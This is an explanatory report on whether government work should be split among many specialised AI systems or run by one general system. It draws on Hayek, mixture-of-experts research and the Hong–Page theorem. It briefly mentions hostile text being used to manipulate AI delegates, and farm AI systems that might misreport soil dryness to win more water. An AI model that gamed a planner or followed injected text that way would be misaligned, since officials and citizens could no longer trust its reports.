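# Specialised political AI systems: dividing the work of government among many AIs

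## Specialised political AI and the idea of one all-knowing system

Political AI is artificial intelligence that advises on public decisions, drafts them, makes them or carries them out. People tend to picture it as a single computer that takes in everything there is to know about a country and runs it. Some writers instead expect many AI systems to share the work of government, each handling one kind of problem, such as water supply or taxation. The idea of dividing the work has no single founder. Parts of it come from economics, the philosophy of science and political theory, and AI researchers have recently restated it in their own terms. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the goal of "a single colossal oracle" and expect governments to need AI systems with different values that check one another. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded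 and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue on engineering grounds for combining many limited systems instead of using one "monolithic" model.

Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as one system rather than many, which is harder to decide than it seems.

### The work political AI does

An AI system can take four roles in government. An adviser supplies information, forecasts or options to someone else, who chooses. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tests six large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots) in this role, using legislative records from the Romanian parliament. A drafter writes the text of a law, regulation or budget for someone else to adopt. New Zealand's law-drafting office has tried using AI to write explanatory notes to bills, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Governments Are Using AI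 To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026). A decider produces output that takes effect without a further decision by anyone. An administrator applies existing decisions to particular cases or explains them to the public, like the Indian chatbot for farmers that Kannan describes in *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously*.

Most of the political worry concerns the line between advising and deciding. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) states a common view that algorithms should assist the people who make political decisions, not replace them. As a rough test, a system is deciding rather than advising if its output takes effect even when the official in charge does nothing.

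The test does not catch every problem. 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок*, a news report on the Ukrainian government's plans, describes models that could propose a state budget to meet set goals, such as 2 per cent growth, protected military spending and higher pay for soldiers. A human would make the final decision, but an official who sees only the two or three budgets a system has produced has already given up much of the choice.

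Describing a system by its role also leaves out how it works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system whose role is to "suggest" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text, which raise different problems for government. So a description of political AI needs a second part, about how narrow the system is and what makes it narrow.

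### A region in drought

This report uses an invented example from here on. A region enters its third dry summer with its reservoirs 40 per cent full. The regional government runs three AI systems. The water system monitors reservoir levels, river flows and household demand, and decides how much water to release each day, within limits set by the elected assembly. The farming system holds data on crops, soils and planting dates, advises on which farms most need irrigation, and administers relief payments. The budget system tracks revenue and spending and drafts a revised budget for the assembly to vote on.

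A system's domain is the class of public problems that the government assigns to it. Each system also has a mandate, a formal statement of what it may decide, on what information and for what purpose.

Decisions in one domain affect the others. Cutting irrigation saves water but ruins part of the harvest, which raises relief claims. Those claims drain the emergency fund that was going to pay for water tankers. Someone has to fit the three systems' work together, and the time, computation and error involved are the coordination cost. The government could leave this job to officials or add an orchestrator, an AI system that splits a task, assigns the parts to other systems and assembles their results. *EconGym* (2025), a simulated economy for testing policies, similarly has separate government agents for taxation and spending, the central bank and pensions, which act within one scenario where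 their policies can support or obstruct each other.

### Training, configuration and mandate

A specialised system is an AI system confined to one domain by its training, its configuration or its mandate, which are very different kinds of limit.

Training sets the strictest limit on what a system can do. One example from Rystrøm and colleagues is the statistical model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its developers fitted it to past child-welfare records. No instruction could make it forecast river flow, because it can do only the task it learned.

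Configuration narrows a general-purpose model with instructions, data, tools and permissions. The water system might be a general language model with a page of instructions, a live feed from the reservoirs and access to the sluice controls. The farming system could be the same model with different instructions and data. Configuration is cheap, and quick to do and undo, but it does little to guarantee that the system will be competent. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on outside companies' general models, had the narrow job of guiding business owners through local rules, yet it wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this to a lack of testing in that domain.

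A mandate limits a system's authority but not its ability. Even if the farming system calculates a better schedule for releasing water than the water system does, the farming system's schedule has no legal force. Changing that would require an act of the assembly, which is slower than editing a page of instructions and happens in public.

A system can be specialised in some of these three senses and not in others. For example, a model might have general training, a configuration for water and a mandate that covers only two of the region's five reservoirs. A specialised system is therefore not necessarily weak or small. Hyland and colleagues define a narrow agent as one that performs well on a small region of all the goals it might have. Within that region it may be close to perfect; their example is a calculator. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine,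 2025) classifies systems by what they do for external users. A system is general if users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, and specialised if it offers few services, however complicated its insides. On this view, a model with trillions of parameters that only recommends videos is specialised.

The weakness of any such count is that a task can be defined broadly or narrowly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that the use of a model that translates social media posts might be described as "social media", "translation", or just predicting the next piece of text. Similarly, "water" could be one domain or thirty, and the definition doesn't specify which.

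The choice between general and specialised models reflects a deeper dispute about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) divides researchers into "realists", who think intelligence is one capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree, and "pluralists", who think it is many capacities, each tied to a setting. Realists lean toward unified models and pluralists toward specialised ones. The dispute matters much more for specialisation by training than for mandates, since a government can confine a very capable general model to managing reservoirs for the same reasons that it confines a very capable judge to the cases before the court.

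### Knowing everything and deciding everything

The rival idea is a single AI system that handles every policy domain and holds all the relevant information. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an extreme version called the "algocrat". It reads all digitised content, from Confucius to patents, genomes and restaurant menus. It also has data on what citizens want, but it isn't bound by those wants. It decides which of them deserve weight and governs by its own view of justice and the common good. Lechterman offers the algocrat as a thought experiment for testing theories of democracy, not as a plan.

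The algocrat has all the information and all the authority, but a system can have one without the other. Lechterman also discusses a scheme from the writer Jamie Susskind in which a central system collects citizens' travel, shopping and search data and builds a detailed profile of public opinion, while politicians continue to make the laws. That system would have nearly complete information about public opinion but make no decisions. Heads of government, by contrast, have some authority over nearly every domain but patchy information about most of them. In the drought region, a merged system could read all three departments' data and only write a weekly report.

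People slide from one property to the other by assuming that "the one who sees more governs better". *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) finds this premise in Plato's philosopher-king, Jeremy Bentham's calculus of happiness and the central planning that the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised. One can doubt that any system could see so much, or accept that it could but deny that this gives it the right to rule. Theories of democracy disagree about the second objection. Lechterman argues that if democracy is justified only by its good results, handing decisions to a reliably better algocrat would become a moral obligation. If democracy also matters because people need to see their society as something of their own making, better results would not be enough to justify handing over decisions, though Lechterman leaves open how much weight that need should carry against large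 reductions in injustice.

Public opinion offers little guidance on whether to use one AI system or many. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, but that support is compatible with either arrangement.

### Cases that test the definitions

Many current language models already divide work internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain a set of smaller networks, known as experts, typically between 8 and 128 of them. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a router gives every expert a weight, keeps the few with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

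y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's internal representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output, and the sum runs over only the selected experts. These experts need not correspond to fields such as medicine or law.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested that picture. For each expert they took the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would select it, and counted how many clusters of related meaning those features fell into. A true domain specialist would give one cluster, while random assignment would give about 16.6. The average was 11.3 in the model gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, so the typical expert handles many small topics with only a little in common. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) likewise finds experts that do fine-grained jobs such as closing brackets in typeset formulas. *What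 Gets Activated* (2026), however, identifies "domain experts" in three families of models. In one of them, Mixtral, the score on mathematics was 0.82 with those experts' weights raised and 0.78 with them lowered. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) locates domain-specific neurons inside experts that serve several domains, which suggests how both findings could hold.

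For political purposes, a mixture-of-experts model would be one system even if every expert in it were a pure specialist. Its operators train and deploy all the experts together, and the assembly cannot give an individual expert a mandate, refuse it access to tax records or ask it for a second opinion. Whether the model is general or specialised depends on what its operators offer it for.

A thousand copies of one model with different instructions are harder to classify as one system or many than the algocrat, but probably more realistic. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy a different subtask and then recombine the results. Instructions can also assign political roles. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), one agent writes policy while others represent the public, governments and companies. If each copy has its own data,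 permissions and mandate, the copies are many systems as far as authority goes, and an auditor can trace a bad release order to the copy in charge of water. The separation is much weaker if the copies differ only in the opening line of their instructions.

Even well-separated copies of a model share the same training, so they have the same blind spots. If the model misreads old rainfall tables, the water copy and the farming copy will both misread them, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This tendency of different systems to be wrong on the same cases is called correlated error, and it weakens any argument that relies on copies to correct one another. A thousand copies are also not a society of AIs, which is a large population of AI agents with their own objectives, lasting interaction and shared rules.

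The last hard case is a system that divides the work by person. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a personal AI agent that would learn that citizen's political views and negotiate legislation with everyone else's agents. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) describes a similar model, in which each AI delegate reflects its owner's opinions, ethical intuitions and spending preferences. The delegates together process every bill and vote on it, and owners can step in at any time. The attraction of these systems is that citizens could have direct democracy without having to read every bill themselves.

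Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested the first step, predicting what a person wants. Volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of proposals from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Six language models, further trained on part of these data, then predicted choices left out of the training. They tended to do better than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always prefer the left-wing candidate's proposals and right-wing voters the other's. This is encouraging, but picking between two ready-made proposals is much easier than voting on an unfamiliar irrigation bill. A delegate that negotiates can also be manipulated, and Gudiño-Rosero studies attacks in which hostile text amplifies some opinions or redirects the consensus.

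Lechterman has two objections that better prediction would not remove. Politics may require expertise and judgment that citizens' existing preferences do not contain. People also often work out what they want by arguing with one another, and the delegates would do this without them. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives as well, but that again leaves citizens out. Lavi worries most about power, because the scheme would need leaders willing to build it and then step aside, and concedes that this makes the proposal almost paradoxical.

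None of these delegates is a specialised system as defined above. A farmer's delegate in the drought region would vote on water limits, relief payments and the budget, so it is a generalist that represents one person. The scheme is not a single general system either, since no one delegate governs. It divides the work by whose preferences each AI represents rather than by domain, and a government could do both. Delegates might vote on how much farmland to sacrifice while the water system worked out the releases.

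### The division of cognitive labour

Specialisation is much older than computers. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory in which ten workers, each doing only a few of the steps, made some 48,000 pins a day. An untrained worker alone might not have made twenty. Smith noticed that thinkers specialise as well, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher applied the idea to science in a 1990 article, "The Division of Cognitive Labor". He argued that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue the less promising method. Suppose ten laboratories all use method A and have a 70 per cent chance of success. If two of them switch to method B, the chance with A might slip to 68 per cent while B has 20 per cent, and if the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 74 per cent. Smith's workers do different parts of one job, as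 in the drought region, where the parts are water, farming and the budget. Kitcher's scientists try different routes to one answer, as three rival water systems with different forecasting methods would. The term "division of cognitive labour" covers both, and means distributing inquiry and problem-solving among several agents so that no one does all of it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a drawback of this in human agencies, where the division of labour that makes expertise possible also scatters knowledge across the organisation, and specialists struggle to understand one another.

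Those who think the benefits of dividing political work among many AIs outweigh the drawbacks have three arguments. The argument from knowledge is that no single system could gather and use all the knowledge good government requires, because so much of it is local, short-lived or unwritten. The argument from diversity is that systems which approach a problem in different ways find solutions and catch mistakes that one system would miss, however capable. The argument from safety is that when limited systems check one another, a failure in one does less harm than a failure in a system with power over everything.

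## Whether one system could know enough to govern

The argument from knowledge comes from a dispute among economists about socialism. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a state which owned all the land and factories could not plan rationally, because without markets in machines and materials it would have no prices for comparing plans. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that this took for granted the knowledge a planner would have to find.

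### Hayek's argument

Hayek concedes that anyone who had all the relevant information, a complete set of preferences and full knowledge of the available means could work out the best plan by logic alone. His first premise is that nobody is in that position, because millions of people each hold incomplete and often contradictory bits of the knowledge.

He allows that a panel of well-chosen experts might command all the science there is, but says a lot of useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle or a cargo ship sailing half empty. Statistics can't convey this to a central office, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Later writers add tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who developed the idea,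 wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", meaning that people can use some knowledge they can't put into words.

Hayek's remaining premise is that circumstances change quickly. A ten-year plan would be much easier to draw up if nothing unexpected happened, but businesses have to adjust daily, for example by finding another supplier when the usual one fails to deliver. The half-empty ship will have sailed by the time a report reaches the centre and an order comes back. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions, because he learns of changes directly and knows what is available to deal with them.

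That person also needs to know something about conditions elsewhere, which Hayek says they can learn from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise. They don't have to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates the argument into a diagnosis about knowledge and a claim about institutions. The claim does not follow from the diagnosis alone, because when knowledge and authority are in different places, one can move either the decisions to the people who have the knowledge or the knowledge to the people who decide. Hayek says the choice depends mainly on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people already know. He had no doubt about the answer in 1945, but technology can change which arrangement does so.

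### Computing, sending and discovering

People who accept Hayek's conclusion give different reasons for it, and better AI helps much more with some of the difficulties they describe than with others.

One explanation is that there is too much to compute. Lange took this view, and in the 1960s he described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" whose equations a computer could solve in under half a second (Cosmos Institute, *AI won't fix central planning*). Albrecht (2023), in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, takes up the economist Daron Acemoglu's similar question of whether supercomputers and AI could get around Hayek's concerns. They can do so only in part, because faster machines help with the computing but don't gather the information it needs. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that the information behind collective decisions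 is almost always spread across a population, whereas the computing can happen at one central point, everywhere at once or anywhere in between.

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, simulated economies of 150 sectors in which a planner works out how much each sector must produce by solving

x = Ax + d

Here d is final demand, A records how much of each good goes into making the others, and x is total output. Fernández Salguero scored the planner and a simulated market on unmet needs, inequality, environmental damage and other failings, with lower scores better. Across ten economies, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31. But Fernández Salguero warns against treating this as a win for planning. The planner had direct access to A while the market's firms did not use it, and in one representative economy 40.7 per cent of the sectors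 had no firm. The simulation supports what Hayek had already conceded, that a planner who has the data can do the sums, but it does not show how the planner would get the data.

Perhaps, then, the problem is how hard it is to send knowledge to the centre. Albrecht describes a measure of this from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which counts the messages an arrangement needs. Suppose that three buyers would pay at most $3, $2 and $1 for some good, and that three sellers would accept no less than $0, $1 and $2. At a price of $1.50, two units change hands. Someone has to announce the price and what each type of trader does at it to convince everyone that it clears the market. This takes six messages, because the last trade follows from the others. Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no efficient arrangement can use less information than a competitive market, and Jordan proved in 1982 that no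 other can use as little. Albrecht concludes, correctly, that AI cannot change this ranking, but the theorems count messages without measuring how hard each one is to send. If sending messages takes almost no effort, needing ten times as many may not be a problem for a planner.

The most radical explanation is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people act. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English version of a lecture from 1968, Hayek remarked that it would be absurd to hold a sporting contest if everyone knew the winner beforehand, and he thought market competition would be just as pointless if its results were known in advance. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people couldn't say in the abstract what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. They find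 out at the airport, when the choice is between $1.99 and the drinking fountain, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. The Cosmos Institute adds the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and the product created part of its own demand.

Processing power and easy communication don't help here, because there is no information yet to process or send. This explanation is also the hardest to check. Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition finds facts when nobody knows those facts in advance. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) adds that innovation has unpredictable consequences, so its benefit to the common good is less clear than defenders of markets suppose. Discovery also doesn't always require a market. A government can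 make discoveries by running a pilot scheme in one valley, and an AI planner could do the same.

### How AI could move control to the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI can remove much of the basis for Hayek's conclusion. They model a firm, and one of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés and ovens. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. A manager can work alone or with headquarters, but the two managers cannot work together without headquarters.

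Ownership matters because it determines what a manager could still earn if talks with headquarters broke down. Under the Shapley rule, the manager's reward for a little extra effort is a weighted average of what that effort would add if the manager worked alone (weight 1/2), with headquarters (1/6) or in the full group of three (1/3).

Two numbers then settle who should own the cafés. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the cafés jointly, and it is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of effort that a manager could realise without headquarters, from 0 to 1. If headquarters owns everything, managers have nothing to fall back on, but the part of their reward that comes from working with headquarters grows by a factor of λ. Their incentives improve overall if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which is to say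 if

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If managers could realise a fifth of the value on their own, joint direction would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next add Hayek's premise. Suppose only the manager can hold the local knowledge and a café is useless without it. If headquarters owned the ovens, it would gain nothing and the manager would lose the fallback, so local ownership is better however large the possible gains from coordination.

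AI changes this by turning local knowledge into something headquarters can own. A model can learn from sales records, transcripts and sensors what only people on the spot used to know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that detailed sales data can now let Walmart's head office know more than a local shopkeeper about surplus stock or a customer's taste in ice cream. Headquarters can then own both the knowledge and the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

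AI also lets headquarters process more. With N managers who are all alike, and a headquarters that can keep track of only K cafés, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can follow two cafés needs λ above 6.2, while one that can follow all ten needs only about 1.24.

These are sufficient conditions, so central ownership might be better even where they fail. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the coordination gain is the same whichever cafés headquarters combines, and that the parties choose whichever arrangement produces the most. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. They also assume that such AI would make tacit knowledge transferable, which they support with examples but do not derive from the model.

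Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list exceptions, which they expect to cover a shrinking share of the economy. People may keep an advantage in reading faces and voices, and in rare cases with little data. Distance can force a local system to act by itself, as a rover on Mars must because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. AI systems will meet situations nobody foresaw, so some may need authority to act on their own. Laws may require a human decision, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot.

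Their evidence so far comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent now. These facts fit the theory, but most of the change came before modern AI, and a very large company can still leave its local managers a lot of discretion.

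The model can also imply decentralisation. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb notes that a franchise's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while the local café often follows a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, the café owner may no longer need headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen but still expect centralisation where local decisions depend heavily on one another. So the model identifies what centralisation depends on but doesn't show that AI must cause it.

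### Replies from the decentralists

Davidson replies that AI can collect information but not contextual knowledge, which people form only in the situation where they have to act. He calls AI backward-looking because it learns from past data. This objection is weak, since a system with live sensors and room to experiment isn't confined to old records, and farmers learn from the past too. His objection to using firms as a model for whole economies is better. Following the economist Murray Rothbard, he argues that a company can plan internally only because outside markets put prices on what it buys and sells. If so, Walmart's success is little evidence that everything could be run from one office. Davidson's own example of General Motors, however, supports both sides. A downturn in 1924 revealed that the company had no reliable data on its car sales. Its president, Alfred Sloan, then made dealers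 report and paid an outside firm for registration figures, which sent more local knowledge to the centre.

The Cosmos Institute doubts that data can capture local knowledge, because someone has to decide what to record. A bank might keep the transcript and the financial figures from a meeting about a loan but not the handshake or the pauses, and a model trained on those records would lack those details too. DBx (2026), writing on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines making a similar argument, that what defeats central planners is the kind of knowledge production depends on, and not a lack of brainpower. Such claims call for some caution, because Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill, and self-driving cars now exist. The Cosmos Institute concedes this but answers that driving is far less ambiguous than dealing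 with human intentions. Even so, a more capable model still couldn't learn from details that nobody recorded.

Robson and Tosi raise a different problem in *AI and Political Economy*. Farmers, shops and banks will have their own AI systems, and a planning AI would have to predict what those systems do. Those systems would also be predicting the planner and one another, so the planner's model would have to include their models of its model, and so on without end. Robson and Tosi conclude that the task is impossible.

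"Impossible" is too strong. Chess players also face opponents who anticipate them, and they manage by looking a limited number of moves ahead. A planner might not have to predict the other systems if it could watch what they did and adjust, but they could learn to exploit its adjustments. If the drought region sends more water to farms that report dry soil, every farm's AI has a reason to report dry soil. A farmer who faces a price for water can decide how much to buy without predicting anybody. But the regress of systems predicting one another is not a reason to prefer three government systems to one, because each of the three would have to predict the farms' systems and the other two.

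Even if central planning fails, decentralised knowledge may also fail, for reasons unrelated to computing. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In the model, people who study their own problems also add to what everyone knows, as a software engineer does by fixing a rare bug and posting the solution. An AI that gives each person tailored advice removes much of the reason to study. Each person loses little by stopping, but shared knowledge shrinks because it needs constant renewal as the world changes. Once it falls below a certain threshold, knowledge and the incentive to learn decline together. The tailored advice then becomes useless, since people no longer understand enough to apply it.

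In this model, moderately accurate AI can do good, but very accurate AI does net harm. Better ways of pooling what people learn reduce the danger. The evidence so far is only suggestive, and consists mainly of falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. If the model is right, a thousand very accurate local advisers could do the same damage without a central planner, each serving one farm and leaving its owner with less reason to learn about soil.

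### Government without prices

Hayek's diagnosis also applies fairly easily to government. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends it to legislators and regulators, who also depend on knowledge that is local and hard to put into words. For example, an assembly that sets water limits doesn't know which wells are about to fail.

His remedy is harder to apply here, because no price shows how much citizens value a village school or a river with fish in it. Asking them doesn't solve the problem. In Albrecht's example, if the government charges people whatever they say they would pay for a road, they will say they don't care about roads. If someone else is paying, they have reason to exaggerate how much they care. Elections give some information about what people value, but a vote for a party covers hundreds of questions at once and doesn't show how strongly the voter feels about any of them.

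In his 1968 lecture, Hayek says that a market serves no single ranking of ends, because each participant pursues their own. An organisation does have such a ranking, he says, and it can use only the knowledge of the people who run it. A government in a drought is like an organisation in this respect, because it has to decide whether drinking water comes before lettuce. It could auction irrigation rights to divide water among farms, but the assembly would still have to decide how much water to auction, and the bids would reflect wealth as well as need.

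Without prices, local decision-makers lose the signal that was supposed to coordinate their choices, so someone has to do that work. A central system loses its best evidence of what people want. It may also lack moral knowledge, if *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* is right to extend Hayek's diagnosis to ethics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model doesn't solve the problem of missing prices. Its parties divide earnings, which they can add up. Before the region could use the model to decide who should control the water, it would have to agree on how many ruined orchards to accept in exchange for a full reservoir.

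### What the farming system knows

In the drought region, a central system could copy all the farming system's data overnight, so the data alone would not give the farming system an advantage.

Farmers know things that are not in the files. To use the Cosmos Institute's example, a farmer may know that one corner of a field drains badly. A soil probe could record that, if somebody thought to put one there. It is harder to record which of her orchards she would let die. She may not know herself until she is offered 60 per cent of her usual water, and she may change her mind when she hears what her neighbours have accepted. The farming system can find this out only by making offers and seeing how farmers respond, which a central system could also do.

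A central system may be unable to obtain information that farmers choose to withhold. *Hivemind* (2026) treats deliberate hoarding of knowledge as an old problem in organisations and proposes that employees' AI agents share know-how directly, based on trust between pairs and without a central administrator. It is not yet known whether this improves sharing in real workplaces, but the concern about trust also applies to governments. A farmer might tell an adviser about an unregistered well but not tell a system that also drafts the budget. She would have some reason to keep quiet, since Albrecht quotes Acemoglu as saying that a planner who could collect all that information "could do lots of bad things with it". A merged system could therefore know less than a separate one.

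That advantage lasts only as long as farmers believe the farming system keeps their information confidential, so it depends on the system's mandate and not on its skill with crops. The system's role in administering relief payments may also weaken this advantage, because it gives farmers a reason to exaggerate their losses when they ask for advice.

All this supports leaving some decisions with farmers, or with systems that work closely with them and have their trust. It doesn't yet support a single farming system for the whole region, which would be a central planner for agriculture and almost as far from the badly drained corner as a system that runs everything. Hayek called the delegation of planning to whole industries a halfway house between central planning and competition, "about which many people talk but which few like when they see it". Knowledge of time and place differs from valley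 to valley, so his argument would more naturally favour a decision-maker for each valley who handled its water, crops and relief together. Expertise, such as hydrology or tax law, does divide by domain, but it is the kind of knowledge Hayek was most willing to leave with a central body. The main reason for having one system for water and another for farming must therefore be something other than Hayek's argument.

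## Whether many different systems solve problems better than one

The argument from diversity may supply that reason, but diversity isn't the same as specialisation. Three rival water systems that forecast the same reservoir levels by different methods are diverse, while the water, farming and budget systems are specialised. Research on groups of problem-solvers mostly concerns diversity, so it supports the drought region's arrangement less than it first seems to.

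### Spreading researchers across methods

Kitcher's ten laboratories did better when two of them left method A for the less promising method B, but a laboratory that only wanted to use the best method would never choose B. Kitcher argues that some would choose it because scientists want credit as well as truth. Suppose that when a method succeeds, every laboratory using it has an equal chance of the credit. If all ten use A, each has a 7 per cent chance (70 divided by 10). After two of them move, each laboratory using A has an 8.5 per cent chance (68 divided by 8) and each using B has a 10 per cent chance (20 divided by 2). If a third laboratory would raise B's chance of success only to 24 per cent, it would have an 8 per cent chance of the credit there and is better off staying with A. The desire for credit therefore leads some laboratories to use B, even though all of them think A is the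 better method.

AI systems don't have careers, so someone has to arrange this division on purpose. The market for AI may work against it. If departments all buy whichever model tops the leaderboards, they are like ten laboratories that all choose A, and no department gains anything extra by choosing differently.

In 2009 the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published a model in which scientists don't know beforehand how promising each approach is. They placed the possible approaches to a research topic on a grid and gave each a height representing the significance of what it would discover, which produced a plain with two hills. Simulated scientists start on the plain and can see only the squares next to them. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, while "mavericks" prefer unvisited ones. Followers by themselves tend to revisit explored squares and often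 miss the peaks. Mavericks find the peaks much more reliably, and a few mavericks also help many followers, who can trail them uphill.

In this model, a maverick who explores the plain loses only time. An AI system managing water could flood a village if it tried new release schedules on a real river, so it would have to do most of its exploring in simulation.

Models of this kind also assume that everyone measures success in the same way. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* objects that scientists with the same evidence sometimes disagree about how good an approach is. The water and farming systems would disagree in this way about a plan that filled the reservoirs by killing the orchards.

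### The Hong–Page theorem

The best-known formal argument for diversity comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They describe conditions under which a randomly chosen group beats a group of the best individual performers, a result they sum up as "diversity trumps ability". Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Diversity and Democracy* that political theorists have used this result to argue for democracy over government by experts.

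In this framework, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and only one solution has the highest value. A problem-solver is a fixed rule that starts from some solution, looks for better ones and stops when it can't find any. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none of them can improve the result.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose its four solutions are plans for releasing water from the drought region's reservoirs, and three AI systems try to improve on whichever plan they start with.

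| Starting plan | Value | System 1 stops at | System 2 stops at | System 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B | A | B |
| B | 1/2 | B | C | B |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |

If every starting plan is equally likely, System 1 reaches an average value of 12/16 and the other two reach 11/16 each. Systems 1 and 2 together always reach D. From plan A, System 1 moves to B, System 2 moves from B to C, and System 1 moves from C to D. System 3 scores the same as System 2 on its own but adds nothing to System 1, because it can't make progress from the one plan where System 1 gets stuck. A second copy of System 1 would add nothing for the same reason.

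Romaniega remarks that a group without System 1 cannot outperform it. This is true if the aim is to reach D, but not if systems are judged by average value. Systems 2 and 3 together stop at C from every start except D, which gives them an average of 13/16, so on that measure the two weaker systems beat System 1, the best single system.

The theorem rests on four main assumptions: no solver ever makes a solution worse; no solver finds the best solution from every starting point; for every solution except the best, at least one solver can move from it to a different one; and a single solver has the highest average score. Hong and Page draw solvers at random from the pool, and the same solver can be drawn many times. They prove that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, such that a random group of N₁ solvers outperforms the best N₁ solvers from another random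 draw of N.

The proof first shows that a large enough random group will contain every kind of solver, so it always reaches the best solution. It then shows that if the pool of N solvers is large enough, the top N₁ are all copies of the best one, so they all get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also ran simulations in which they put 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and jumps ahead by one of those distances whenever that leads to a higher value. With step lengths of up to 12, the ten best solvers working together reached an average of 92.56, and ten random solvers reached 94.53. With lengths of up to 20, the figures were 93.52 and 96.08. The best solvers tended to share step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points. The random solvers' advantage shrank in larger groups, where twenty of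 the best reached 93.78 and twenty random solvers reached 94.72.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two solutions can have the same value. In her counterexample, solutions b and c are equally good. One solver moves from b to c and another moves from c back to b, so the group never reaches the best solution. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value removes this problem.

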